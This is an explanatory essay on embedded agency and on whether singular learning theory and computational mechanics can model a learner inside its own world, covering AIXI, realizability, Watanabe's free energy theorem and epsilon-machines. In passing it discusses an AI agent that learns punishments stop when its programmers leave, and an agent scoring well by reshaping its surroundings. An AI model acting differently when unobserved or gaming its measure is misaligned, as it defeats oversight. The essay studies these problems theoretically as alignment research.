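# Can singular learning theory and computational mechanics describe a learner inside the world it learns about?

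## What did embedded agency ask of a theory of learning?

Singular learning theory, which belongs to Bayesian statistics, explains which solutions a learner (a neural network, say) settles on as its data accumulate. Computational mechanics, which comes from the physics of complex systems, describes the smallest predictor that forecasts a process as well as the process's past allows. In their standard forms, both theories assume that a data-generating process, also called the source or the true distribution, produces data according to a fixed probability law. The learner receives the data but is not part of the process and cannot affect it.

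That arrangement fits many problems well. A model that learns to tell cats from dogs in a fixed collection of photographs has no influence on the photographs. The arrangement fits less well when the learner is a robot, a trading program or a chatbot whose conversations end up in its own training data, because each is part of the world it learns about.

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act in. An embedded agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same material, and has no fixed input and output channels. A theory that treats an agent as dualistic instead models it as standing outside its environment and interacting with it only through set actions and observations. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is the best-known survey of the subject. They wrote it as part of the research programme of the Machine Intelligence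 Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain the problem with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

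Emmy is playing real life. She has no function to feed choices into. She has an environment, the environment contains her, and whatever she ends up choosing is one more fact about it. In the authors' phrase, "Emmy is the universe poking itself." They list four complications:

- she has no well-defined input and output channels;
- she is smaller than her environment;
- she can reason about herself and improve herself;
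- she consists of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

These complications are connected. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts to improve. A world much larger than Emmy may contain a copy of her, and if two robots with the same experiences run the same code, it is unclear whether a decision controls one robot or both. A more recent paper, *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), formalizes part of this picture by defining the environment as a universal computer and the agent as one of the computations it carries out.

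Demski and Garrabrant draw four subproblems from these complications. Decision theory, in their usage, is the problem of how an agent can compare actions when it can also work out which action it will take. Their example is an agent that may take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and that searches for proofs about the results. Given enough time, a simple agent of this kind proves that taking the ten would yield nothing, and so takes the five. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the ten, and a false premise implies anything. Robust delegation concerns an agent whose successor, which it builds, or whose own later self is more intelligent than it is now and so hard for it to check. Subsystem alignment concerns parts of an agent that start pursuing goals of their own.

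Embedded world-models, the remaining subproblem, bears most directly on theories of learning. Unlike an agent larger than its environment, Emmy has no straightforward way to hold an exact model of her world, think through the consequences of every action, or list every way the world might be. To model the world in every detail, she would need a self-model as big as she is. Demski and Garrabrant group several problems under this heading. High-level models must describe tables and chairs without tracking each atom, and models at different levels of detail must fit together. An agent may also discover that its goals refer to things its best theory no longer contains, or have to reason about how many copies of itself exist.

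Demski and Garrabrant allow that Emmy, though small, might know the true physics and the exact initial conditions and still be unable to compute most of what follows from them. They call this logical uncertainty. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning cannot represent it, because a Bayesian reasoner by definition knows every consequence of its beliefs.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

A two-layer theory already exists for Alexei, and embedded agency took it as the model of what a theory for Emmy should achieve.

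*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) restates a prediction problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. The environment can be any computer program that prints bits one at a time. On each turn the agent gives a probability that the next bit is a 1, then sees the bit. It begins with a prior over all programs in which a program $\ell$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit program. After seeing each bit, the agent discards every program that would have printed something else. The probability it then gives for a 1 is the fraction of the remaining weight on programs that print a 1 next. This procedure is called Solomonoff induction, and its predictions converge to the true probabilities if a computable probability law produces the bits.

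The procedure also has a guarantee that holds for any data source. The agent's forecast is a weighted mixture of the programs' forecasts, so the agent assigns any string of data at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that a given $\ell$-bit program assigns to it. With logarithmic scoring, the agent's total loss can therefore exceed that program's by at most $\ell$ bits, however long the string is.

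AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds action. On each turn, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are now programs that take in the history of actions and return observations and rewards, again with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI finds the plan with the highest expected reward up to some time horizon, takes the first step, updates on the resulting observation and reward, and plans again. No physical computer can run AIXI, but it is still used as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence.

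AIXI is also a mathematical version of Alexei. Because AIXI is uncomputable and its environments are computable, Demski and Garrabrant describe it as made of a different and more powerful sort of stuff than its world.

### The anvil

The best-known illustration of what this leaves out is a robot that runs an approximation of AIXI and could drop an anvil on itself. AIXI's formula fixes how it will choose every future action: it updates on its whole history and maximises expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy. An environment program can change what AIXI observes, but not the machinery that observes and chooses, because that machinery is not in the program. None of AIXI's hypotheses can therefore express "The anvil will smash the computer,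 and after that nothing will be computing my next action." AIXI can predict a change in its observations, such as its camera going dark, but it will still plan actions to take afterwards.

In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Rob Bensinger discusses possible repairs with an invented defender of AIXI. The defender first suggests a scanner that reports the states of the machine's own transistors as observations. Bensinger answers that AIXI might then predict the scanner's readings perfectly but would still treat its future choices as coming from outside the hardware, because more data do not enlarge the set of hypotheses. The defender next proposes punishing AIXI for going near dangerous things. This would teach it what its programmers think is dangerous, but an agent that predicts well will notice that the punishments stop when the programmers leave the room. A third proposal is to add a special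 symbol for death, after which nothing can follow. But AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, and for any program that reproduces all past observations and then prints "death" after the anvil falls, a shorter one reproduces the same past and carries on as before. An agent that has never seen the symbol therefore gives it little weight.

I would put the conclusion less strongly than people often do. Modern versions of the formalism, such as Wyeth and Hutter's, allow the stream of observations to stop, so AIXI can in some sense expect an end. But a program that stops describes the end of everything AIXI models, not a world that continues with a broken robot in it. Bensinger also conceded in the discussion under his essay that his criticism would be badly wrong if AIXI started without a conception of death and reliably acquired one. Whether variants of AIXI can do so needs to be settled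 by proof, but for a long time people argued about it mostly from intuition.

### Naturalized induction and realizability

The general problem behind the anvil is naturalized induction, the problem of how a reasoner should form hypotheses about a world that contains the reasoner. Bensinger, writing up ideas of MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced it in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) as a gap in the leading models of induction, which give reasoners no way to treat their own computations as processes in the world. In the discussion under a later essay, *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, he described it as the problem of choosing an artificial reasoner's priors given that the reasoner is a physical process like any other.

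His worked example is an agent called Cai, which receives a sequence of colours and supposes that it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid. Cai needs laws for how the tiles change and a bridge hypothesis, a rule that connects the tiles to the colours it experiences. One theory has a simple bridge (black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow, grey ones magenta) and complicated laws. Another has very simple laws and a messier bridge, in which a grey tile to the north looks the same as a black one. Both fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different futures. AIXI does not face this choice, because its formula fixes the bridge in advance by defining experience as the output of the environment program.

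Soares approached the same problem by asking what an embedded counterpart to Solomonoff's problem would need, and found three pieces missing. First, nobody can yet say which environments an embedded algorithm should face, since almost no programs contain that algorithm and "contain" lacks a definition. Second, there is no satisfactory way to score the algorithm, because an embedded agent might do well by building a new sensor or making its surroundings easier to predict. Third, it is unclear what a preference for simplicity means over a set of "possible realities".

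Shrinking the inductor until it fits inside a computer does not help either. An inductor that considers only programs shorter than some length, running for at most $t$ steps per turn, must itself run for more than $t$ steps per turn to simulate them all. Any world that contains it must also run for more than $t$ steps per turn, so the inductor assigns zero probability to every world in which it exists.

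A learning problem is realizable if the true law is among the learner's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. Bayesian theory often assumes this for convenience. The assumption holds for Solomonoff's inductor and AIXI whenever the world is computable, but a world that contains AIXI is not computable. An appendix to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of one AIXI meeting another, where the true environment lies outside the hypotheses of both. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, also described embedded agency as closely tied to non-realizability in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research.

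The bound on prediction loss holds without realizability, because its derivation assumes nothing about the true environment. But Demski and Garrabrant note that the learner's beliefs may still oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may be poor. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions assume realizability. Good prediction doesn't guarantee good choices, because a log score only penalises errors about what happened, while a choice also depends on forecasts for the options the agent did not take.

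### Three questions for the two theories

*Can the learner's hypotheses include a world that contains the learner?* This is the realizability question for an embedded learner. A theory might satisfy realizability exactly, or it might give useful guarantees when the best available hypothesis is only an approximation. Solomonoff induction gives such guarantees for prediction, but its hypotheses don't include a world that contains it.

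*Can the learner model itself?* A self-model is a representation that lets a system predict its own future outputs or states. It need not be complete, and a complete and explicit one would have to represent itself representing itself without end. A learner can appear in its own world-model without having a self-model. Bensinger mentions that Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood. Aristotle's picture of the world included brains, his own among them, but he did not know that his brain did his thinking.

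*Does the theory still apply when the learner's outputs change the source?* Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still being built, while the builders consult each map and build the road to make it wrong. No definite map can be right. In most of machine learning, realizability may be false, but it can be assumed without contradiction. When others predict the learner and respond, as in rock-paper-scissors, even assuming it can be inconsistent. Game theory avoids this contradiction by letting players randomise, and later work on AIXI uses a related device, the reflective oracle.

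AIXI handles part of this third matter because its environments respond to its actions, but they do so only through a declared channel and by a fixed rule. Soares's Heating Up game shows an effect outside that channel. A box lets each agent take one prize, but an agent that can reverse a certain hash, which takes a lot of computation, may crack the box and take ten. The box also contains a thermometer, and it destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward therefore depends on how much the agent computes as well as on what it does, and Hutter's framework has no way to represent the heat.

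Data depend on the learner, in this sense, when their law changes with the learner's parameters or outputs. Data can mention the learner without depending on the learner in this way. A woman who looks through old photographs of herself is learning from data about herself, but the photographs stay the same whatever she concludes, so a standard theory applies to them as it would to photographs of anybody else. Data can also depend on a learner they don't mention. A traffic forecaster who announces on the radio that the bridge will be clear sends drivers to the bridge, so the number of cars that evening depends on what he said. "The true distribution" of evening traffic is therefore undefined until one specifies the forecast.

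Data can be about the learner and also have a distribution that depends on the learner. Readings from the scanner on AIXI's transistors are an example, since the transistors are part of the learner and change state as it computes. A stored scan from last year would still be about the learner, but its distribution would not depend on the learner. AIXI treats both scans the same way, as bits that some outside program sends through a channel.

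## Where does singular learning theory place the learner?

In singular learning theory, as in Solomonoff's problem, a learner receives data from a source and updates its beliefs. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give exactly the same predictions. Older statistical theory assumes that one setting is best and that the fit gets worse in every direction away from it.

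### A source, a model and a prior

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, sets out the standard form. A true distribution $q(x)$ produces $n$ samples $X_1, \dots, X_n$, each independent of the others. The learner has a model $p(x|w)$, which is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter $w$ with $d$ components. In a neural network, $w$ is the list of weights. The learner also has a prior $\varphi(w)$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the learner's beliefs about $w$ after it has seen the samples:

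$$p(w|X_1,\dots,X_n) \propto \varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i|w).$$

The loss of a parameter $w$ is the average of $-\log p(x|w)$ over data from the source, $L(w) = -\int q(x)\log p(x|w)\,dx$. The learner cannot compute this because it doesn't know $q$, but it can compute $L_n(w)$, the same average over the $n$ samples it has seen. The posterior weight of $w$ is proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}$, and learning is the movement of this weight through the parameter space as $n$ grows.

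The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total weight, $F_n = -\log\int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw$. Watanabe's central theorem describes how it grows with the data:

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + R_n.$$

Here $w_0$ is a parameter with the lowest possible loss, $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, $m$ is a positive integer called the multiplicity, and $R_n$ is a random remainder that does not grow with $n$. A source is regular for a model if exactly one parameter minimizes the loss and the loss curves upward from it in every direction. In that case $\lambda = d/2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and $m = 1$. The formula then reduces to a criterion that Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, which penalizes a model in proportion to its number of parameters. Otherwise the source is singular for the model, and the penalty is usually smaller.

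### What the learning coefficient measures

Two small models show where the number comes from. Both predict $y$ from $x$, which has mean 0 and variance 1, but $y$ is actually noise unrelated to $x$.

The linear model predicts $w_1 + w_2x$. Its excess loss, meaning its loss above the minimum, is proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so the parameters with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ fill a disc whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$. The learning coefficient is the exponent of $\varepsilon$ in that area, which is 1.

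The product model predicts $w_1w_2x$ and is about the smallest possible two-layer network. Its excess loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best parameters form a cross along the two axes. When both weights lie between $-1$ and $1$, the parameters with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ cover an area of $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\bigr)$. The power of $\varepsilon$ is now $1/2$, so the learning coefficient is $1/2$, and the logarithm appears because the multiplicity is 2.

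At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the disc covers less than 0.01 per cent of the square, and the cross covers 5.6 per cent. Both models have two parameters, so they would be equally complex by parameter count. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain the learning coefficient as roughly how many more bits of precision one needs to halve an error that is already small. Halving the error takes about one bit in the linear model and about half a bit in the product model.

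For more complicated losses, Watanabe uses Heisuke Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry. The theorem gives new coordinates $u$ in which the excess loss is locally a product of even powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, and the volume element is multiplied by a factor $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, and the multiplicity is the number of coordinates that attain this minimum. The product model already has this form, with $k = (1,1)$ and $h = (0,0)$, so both coordinates give $1/2$.

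The free energy depends on volume because $n$ samples multiply the weight of a parameter with excess loss $K$ by about $e^{-nK}$. This factor is close to 1 when $K$ is much smaller than $1/n$ and close to 0 when $K$ is much larger, so the total remaining weight is roughly the volume of parameters with excess loss below $1/n$. That volume scales as $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, and taking minus its logarithm gives $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$.

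*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (Watanabe, 2022) tests the theory's predictions in a case where the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is known exactly. The source produces noisy 8-by-8 matrices around a matrix of rank 2, and the model is a product of two matrices with six hidden factors, four more than it needs. Half the effective number of parameters is 30, but $\lambda$ is 24. The theory predicts an error on new data of about $\lambda/n$, which is 0.12 for 200 samples. The average error across 200 trials was 0.117. The Akaike criterion, an older estimate that relies on regularity, gave 0.150.

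Nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly for large networks in general, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling weights near a trained solution and measuring how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means a low coefficient. They tested the method on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the true coefficients are known. In an image classifier, they found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to solutions with lower estimated coefficients. The method works without knowing $q$, but it needs samples from $q$, and $q$ must stay the same while they are collected.

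### When the posterior changes its mind

The formula also holds within a small region around any local minimum of the loss, where the local learning coefficient takes the place of the global one. It therefore gives a way to compare two solutions. Suppose that solution B has a loss lower by 0.01 than solution A, but a learning coefficient higher by 5. Ignoring the smaller terms, the free energies differ by

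$$F_A - F_B \approx 0.01\,n - 5\log n.$$

B wins once $n/\log n$ exceeds 500, which happens near $n = 4{,}170$. Exponentiating the difference gives the odds.

| Samples | B's gain in fit ($0.01n$) | B's extra cost ($5\log n$) | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | about 45 billion to 1 for A |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | about 4 to 1 for A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | even |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | about 1,700 to 1 for B |

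So the learner almost completely ignores B for thousands of samples, then abandons A for B within a few hundred more. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) compares such jumps to phase transitions in physics.

The figure of 4,170 is an average, because the fit term depends on the samples drawn. If B is the truth, chance can move the switch by roughly a thousand samples in either direction. The error on new data falls as $\lambda/n$, without the logarithm, so B predicts better than A from about $n = 500$, but the posterior still favours A for more than three thousand samples after that. Watanabe notes that minimising the free energy and minimising the prediction loss are different aims in general, because complexity adds $\lambda\log n$ to the free energy and only $\lambda$ to $n$ times the prediction loss.

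All of this concerns a learner that updates by Bayes' rule, but real networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts one set of weights step by step. Elliott and colleagues report that earlier researchers confirmed the predicted transitions for Bayesian learning in small models, but they call the link to gradient descent conjectural. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists this link as a central open question.

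### What each assumption does in the proof

The theorem requires the parameter set to be closed and bounded and the loss to be analytic, a strong form of smoothness. These technical conditions matter little for an embedded learner compared with the assumptions about the source.

Even the definitions in singular learning theory assume a fixed source, $q$. The loss is an average over $q$, $w_0$ is the best parameter for $q$, and the learning coefficient depends on the model, the prior and the source together. In Watanabe's matrix example, the six-factor model has a coefficient of 24 because the source has rank 2. With a source of rank 6, the same model would have a coefficient of 30. If the source changed during learning, there would be no single coefficient to put in the formula, and the comparison of A with B would lose its meaning.

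The free energy theorem needs independent samples because Watanabe has to bound the random error between the sample loss and the true loss for all parameters $w$ at once. He shows that these errors, after rescaling, converge jointly to a Gaussian process, which is a Gaussian distribution over functions. This is a form of the central limit theorem, and the version he uses requires independent draws from one distribution. He needs the same convergence to show that parameters far from the optimum contribute almost nothing.

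Dependent data can often be grouped into larger samples that are independent of one another. The words in a sentence depend on one another, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) treats each whole sequence as one sample, and the sequences as independent. This works when there are many sequences. An embedded learner has only one history, in which what happens today depends on what happened yesterday. If the whole history is one sample, then $n = 1$, and theorems about large $n$ don't help. Watanabe writes that methods for evaluating models and priors on dependent data, such as time series, are not yet fully developed.

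Singular learning theory assumes that samples are identically distributed, and uses this to connect the free energy to prediction. The expected loss on the next sample equals the expected increase in free energy from one more sample, and because $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n$ is about $\lambda/n$, this gives the error rate in the matrix experiment. The argument works only if the next sample comes from the same distribution as the others. This assumption is easier to relax than independence. When an experimenter fixes the inputs of a regression in advance, each output has its own distribution. Watanabe notes that one of his estimates of prediction loss is still valid in that case, although leave-one-out cross-validation is not. Elliott and colleagues' extension to reinforcement learning also keeps independence and drops identical distributions.

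The free energy theorem requires a condition called relatively finite variance, which is weaker than realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. For each parameter $w$, take the log ratio of the best model's probability for a sample to $w$'s probability. The average of this log ratio is the excess loss $K(w)$, and the condition is that the average of the log ratio's square is at most a constant times $K(w)$. Parameters with almost as low a loss as the best one must therefore make almost the same predictions, sample by sample.

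Under this condition, the evidence against $w$ after $n$ samples is about $nK(w)$, with a random error of about $\sqrt{nK(w)}$ or less. The two are comparable only where both are about 1, so the error can add only a bounded amount to the free energy. *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) gives an example where the condition fails. The data are points in a plane, drawn from a bell curve centred on the origin. The model is a bell curve of the same width whose centre must lie on a path that never reaches the origin. The path is closest to the origin where its parameter $a$ is 0, and there it runs almost at right angles to the line back to the origin. A small step along the path therefore barely changes the distance to the origin, and the excess loss is only $a^4/2$. But the step moves the predictions by about $a$, so the random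 error grows as $a\sqrt{n}$. The evidence and its error now balance at $a \approx n^{-1/6}$, where both are about $n^{1/3}$. The learner's average loss then differs from the best possible by an amount of order $n^{-2/3}$ rather than $1/n$.

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, study a different failure. Their true curve rises, stays flat and falls again, symmetrically, but each curve in their model only rises or only falls. Two parameters are therefore equally good but make different predictions. The posterior can concentrate on whichever one fits the samples so far better, which adds a term $-\mu\sqrt{n}$ to the free energy. For large $n$, this term outweighs the complexity term. The difference between the two parameters' log-likelihoods is a random walk with no drift, so the better-fitting parameter keeps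 changing however many samples arrive. This is exactly the case Demski and Garrabrant warned about, in which a learner without the truth among its hypotheses might oscillate forever.

Watanabe proved that the variance condition holds if the truth is either realizable or regular for the model. An embedded learner is smaller than its world, so the truth will usually be unrealizable. If the learner is a neural network, the truth will usually be singular too, and then neither guarantee applies. *Math for AI safety* describes the condition as mild, and it is for many statistical problems. For an embedded neural network, the condition may still hold, but somebody would have to show this for the particular model and source.

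### An unknown source is still a fixed one

Watanabe's 2022 paper is about learners who know that all their models are wrong, so it might seem to go further towards embedded agency. He begins with "a person, an agent, or an artificial intelligence" who chooses a model and a prior and regards both as fictions. He argues that this choice commits the learner to more than they may have noticed.

The argument depends on exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items. Anyone who uses a model $p(x|w)$ with a prior, and treats samples as independent given $w$, treats the data as exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as though someone had first drawn a distribution $q$ at random and then sampled from it repeatedly. So anyone who accepts the model and the prior must also accept that some $q$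 exists, along with a law $Q$ from which it was drawn. Watanabe calls doing otherwise a mathematical contradiction.

He leaves open whether the source is a feature of the world or only an object in the modeller's mathematics, and the theorems hold either way. If there are scientific grounds to think the source is real, cross-validation and similar measures have an objective meaning. If not, they show how adequate the model is within the modeller's own analysis.

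De Finetti's theorem therefore shows what an exchangeable model presupposes, but it doesn't supply a fixed source where the world has none. A learner can adopt such a model even for data that are not exchangeable. Suppose the traffic forecaster always predicts a repeat of the previous evening, and drivers respond in a way that makes him wrong. After a jam he announces another jam, people stay at home, and the bridge is clear. The next evening he announces a clear bridge, and they all drive onto it. Four evenings that alternate are then far likelier than two jams followed by two clear evenings, although each sequence contains two of both. Independent draws from a single $q$, known or unknown, can't produce that difference in likelihood. In Watanabe's paper, the learner doesn't know the source and can't change it.

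### The parameter appears on one side only

Singular learning theory places the learner outside the process that produces its data. Watanabe's artificial intelligence constructs the model $p(x|w)$ and the prior $\varphi(w)$. These and the posterior depend on the parameter $w$, but the source $q(x)$ does not. The source affects the samples, which affect the posterior and, through it, the forecast, but the forecast does not affect the source or the samples.

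The loss of a parameter $w$ is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the data are in themselves, plus the divergence between the source and the model. When the source doesn't depend on $w$, its entropy cancels when we compare two parameters, so a lower loss means a model closer to the truth. If the source depended on $w$, as $q_w$, its entropy would vary with $w$ and would no longer cancel. A parameter could then have a low loss because it makes the data easy to predict, and $w_0$ would no longer be simply the closest approximation to a fixed truth. The varying entropy term captures Soares's worry about an agent that scores well by simplifying its surroundings. Performative prediction, the study of forecasts that change their own targets, starts from losses of this kind.

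Of the three questions that embedded agency raises, the standard theory can best express the one about realizability. The distribution $q$ can be the law of observations in a world that contains the learner, as long as that law is fixed and the observations are independent. The learner's hypotheses need not include $q$, because the theory measures everything relative to the best approximation among them. This is weaker than what Soares asked for, because the hypotheses are distributions over observations, not descriptions of worlds that could contain the learner, and because the guarantee depends on the variance condition.

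The theory can describe a self-model only as a model of data about the learner. A language model's training text may include articles about it, descriptions of its architecture and transcripts of conversations with an earlier version. Like the stored scan of AIXI's transistors, this text is fixed before learning begins, so a solution that models it has a learning coefficient like any other. The theory does not cover a live readout of the weights during training.

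The theory cannot express the remaining question, about outputs that change the source. It can describe each training run in a series separately, even if every run uses text written by the previous model, because the text is fixed within a run. But describing the series as a single learning process, in which each solution helps determine the next source, would require a rule for how $q$ depends on $w$, and the standard theory has none.

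## Where does computational mechanics place the predictor?

A learner in singular learning theory does not know the law that produces its data, and it uses the data to choose among parameters. In computational mechanics, the law is usually known from the start, and the problem is how much of the past a predictor must store to forecast the future as well as the whole past would allow. The physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues developed computational mechanics from the study of chaos, where exact equations can produce behaviour that nobody can forecast for long.

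### Causal states and the epsilon-machine

A process, in this theory, is an endless sequence of symbols with a probability law. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$\overleftarrow{x} \sim \overleftarrow{x}' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \Pr(\overrightarrow{X}\mid\overleftarrow{x}) = \Pr(\overrightarrow{X}\mid\overleftarrow{x}').$$

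A predictor that stores only the current causal state forecasts as well as one that stores the entire past. Merging two causal states would make its forecasts worse, and splitting one would make it store a distinction that doesn't improve them.

The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. By definition, two pasts in the same causal state give the same probability to every future, including those that begin with a 1, so they still share a causal state after a 1 arrives. The predictor can therefore update its state without going back to the past. The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states, the probability of each symbol in each state, and the state to which each symbol leads.

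Statistical complexity measures the predictor's memory. If the process spends a fraction $\pi_\sigma$ of its time in causal state $\sigma$, it is the entropy of those fractions, $C = -\sum_\sigma \pi_\sigma\log_2\pi_\sigma$. No predictor that forecasts equally well has a lower statistical complexity. The entropy rate $h$ is the average uncertainty that remains about the next symbol when the causal state is known.

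The golden mean process is a standard example. It produces a sequence of 0s and 1s. After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0, it is always 1. The process can produce 2, 3, 5 and 8 different strings of length 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gets its name because the ratio of each count to the one before it approaches the golden mean as the strings get longer.

Only the last symbol matters for the future, so there are two causal states. Call them free (the last symbol was a 1) and forced (it was a 0). The process can enter the forced state only from the free state, and it does so half the time, so $\pi_{\text{forced}} = \tfrac12\pi_{\text{free}}$. The weights add up to 1, which makes them 2/3 for free and 1/3 for forced. The two measures are then

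$$C = -\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23 - \tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13 = 0.918 \text{ bits}, \qquad h = \tfrac23\cdot 1 + \tfrac13\cdot 0 = 0.667 \text{ bits per symbol}.$$

The predictor's memory holds more information than the past and future share. This shared information, called the excess entropy, is only about 0.25 bits here, which is the uncertainty about a symbol before seeing the past (0.918) minus the uncertainty afterwards (0.667). *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) mistakenly gives the excess entropy of this process as equal to its statistical complexity. The two differ because a 1 leads to the free state from either state, so the stored distinction no longer matters once a 1 arrives.

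### Belief states

Someone who starts watching a process halfway through doesn't know its current state, even if they know the whole epsilon-machine. Their belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given what they have seen so far. For the golden mean process, the belief before the first symbol is 2/3 on the free state and 1/3 on the forced state, and seeing that symbol removes all uncertainty about the current state.

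An observer can take longer to identify the current state of the Even Process, in which 1s come in blocks of even length between 0s. It has two causal states, depending on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. Their weights are again 2/3 and 1/3, so the statistical complexity and entropy rate are the same as for the golden mean process. If an observer starts watching in the middle of a long run of 1s, Bayes' rule moves the probability of the even state from 2/3 to 1/2 after the first 1, back to 2/3 after the second, and so on until the run ends. The first 0 shows that the process is in the even state, because the odd state never produces a 0.

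These beliefs and the transitions between them form another machine, called the mixed-state presentation. An observer who has it can forecast their own future beliefs. Before seeing any symbols, the observer can work out that after one symbol they have a 1/3 chance of being certain and a 2/3 chance of being evenly divided. The mixed-state presentation is a limited self-model, because it covers the observer's beliefs about the process but not the brain or computer that holds them. It also works only if the observer's beliefs don't affect the process.

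### What the assumptions are for

The standard theory assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time. Without this, a past might not determine a forecast. If the fair coin in the golden mean process gradually wore down until it favoured 1s, the forecast after a past ending in 1 would be different in ten years' time from what it is this year. One could define separate causal states for each date, but their long-run weights would not exist in general, and neither would the statistical complexity or entropy rate calculated from them.

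Estimating the machine from a single long record also requires assuming that the process is ergodic, meaning that averages over one long sequence equal averages over all the sequences that might have occurred. Without this assumption, the record might come from one of several processes, and we could not learn about the others from it.

Paul Riechers, who works on applying computational mechanics to neural networks, said in episode 36 of the podcast AXRP that belief updating doesn't require stationarity. If the process is stationary, some belief states keep recurring, and these are the causal states of the epsilon-machine. Riechers considers belief updating the more basic idea and attributes the emphasis on epsilon-machines partly to the field's history.

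The other assumption is that the observer does not disturb the process. This lets us speak of the causal states of a process without saying who is predicting it. Suppose that whenever the golden mean process is in its free state, a forecaster announces the next symbol, and the process produces the opposite symbol with probability 3/4. If the forecaster always announces 1, the long-run weights of the states become 4/7 and 3/7, and the statistical complexity rises to 0.985 bits. If the forecaster always announces 0, the weights become 4/5 and 1/5, and the complexity falls to 0.722 bits. If the forecaster alternates between the two announcements, the number of causal states doubles to four, because the past now also helps predict the next announcement.

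Each of these forecasters faces a stationary process with its own epsilon-machine. But because changing the predictor changes the process, "the smallest optimal predictor of the process" no longer refers to a single machine. Extending the theory to predictors that act requires either the epsilon-transducer, which describes how inputs lead to outputs, or a description of the joint process that the agent and environment produce.

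### Belief states inside transformers

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, learns by predicting the next symbol in a sequence, so computational mechanics gives a hypothesis about what it should represent. Riechers cites a 2001 result by Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield, which implies that predicting the next symbol as well as possible also means predicting the entire future as well as possible. The probability of a long future is a product of next-symbol probabilities, each given the symbols before it. A predictor that is optimal at every step must therefore keep whatever information later steps will need, not just the odds for the next symbol.

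*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), by Adam Shai, Riechers and colleagues, tests this hypothesis on small transformers trained on processes with a known structure. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and an observer can never be sure which one it is in. Each belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The points that Bayes' rule produces form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's activations to these points and found the fractal in the activations.

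Another process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but a good predictor must remember the first bit to predict the third. The network's activations differed between such cases, even though the immediate predictions were the same.

A linear fit shows that the information is present in the activations, but not how the network computes it or whether the network uses it. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025) shows that attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier positions, performs a restricted version of Bayesian updating. The paper uses that restriction to predict the attention patterns and the geometry in detail. *Neural Networks Leverage Nominally Quantum and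 Post-Quantum Representations* (2025) extends the finding to processes that no classical model with finitely many hidden states can generate, but that have compact descriptions in the mathematics of quantum theory or a generalization of it. Transformers and recurrent networks both learned the compact descriptions.

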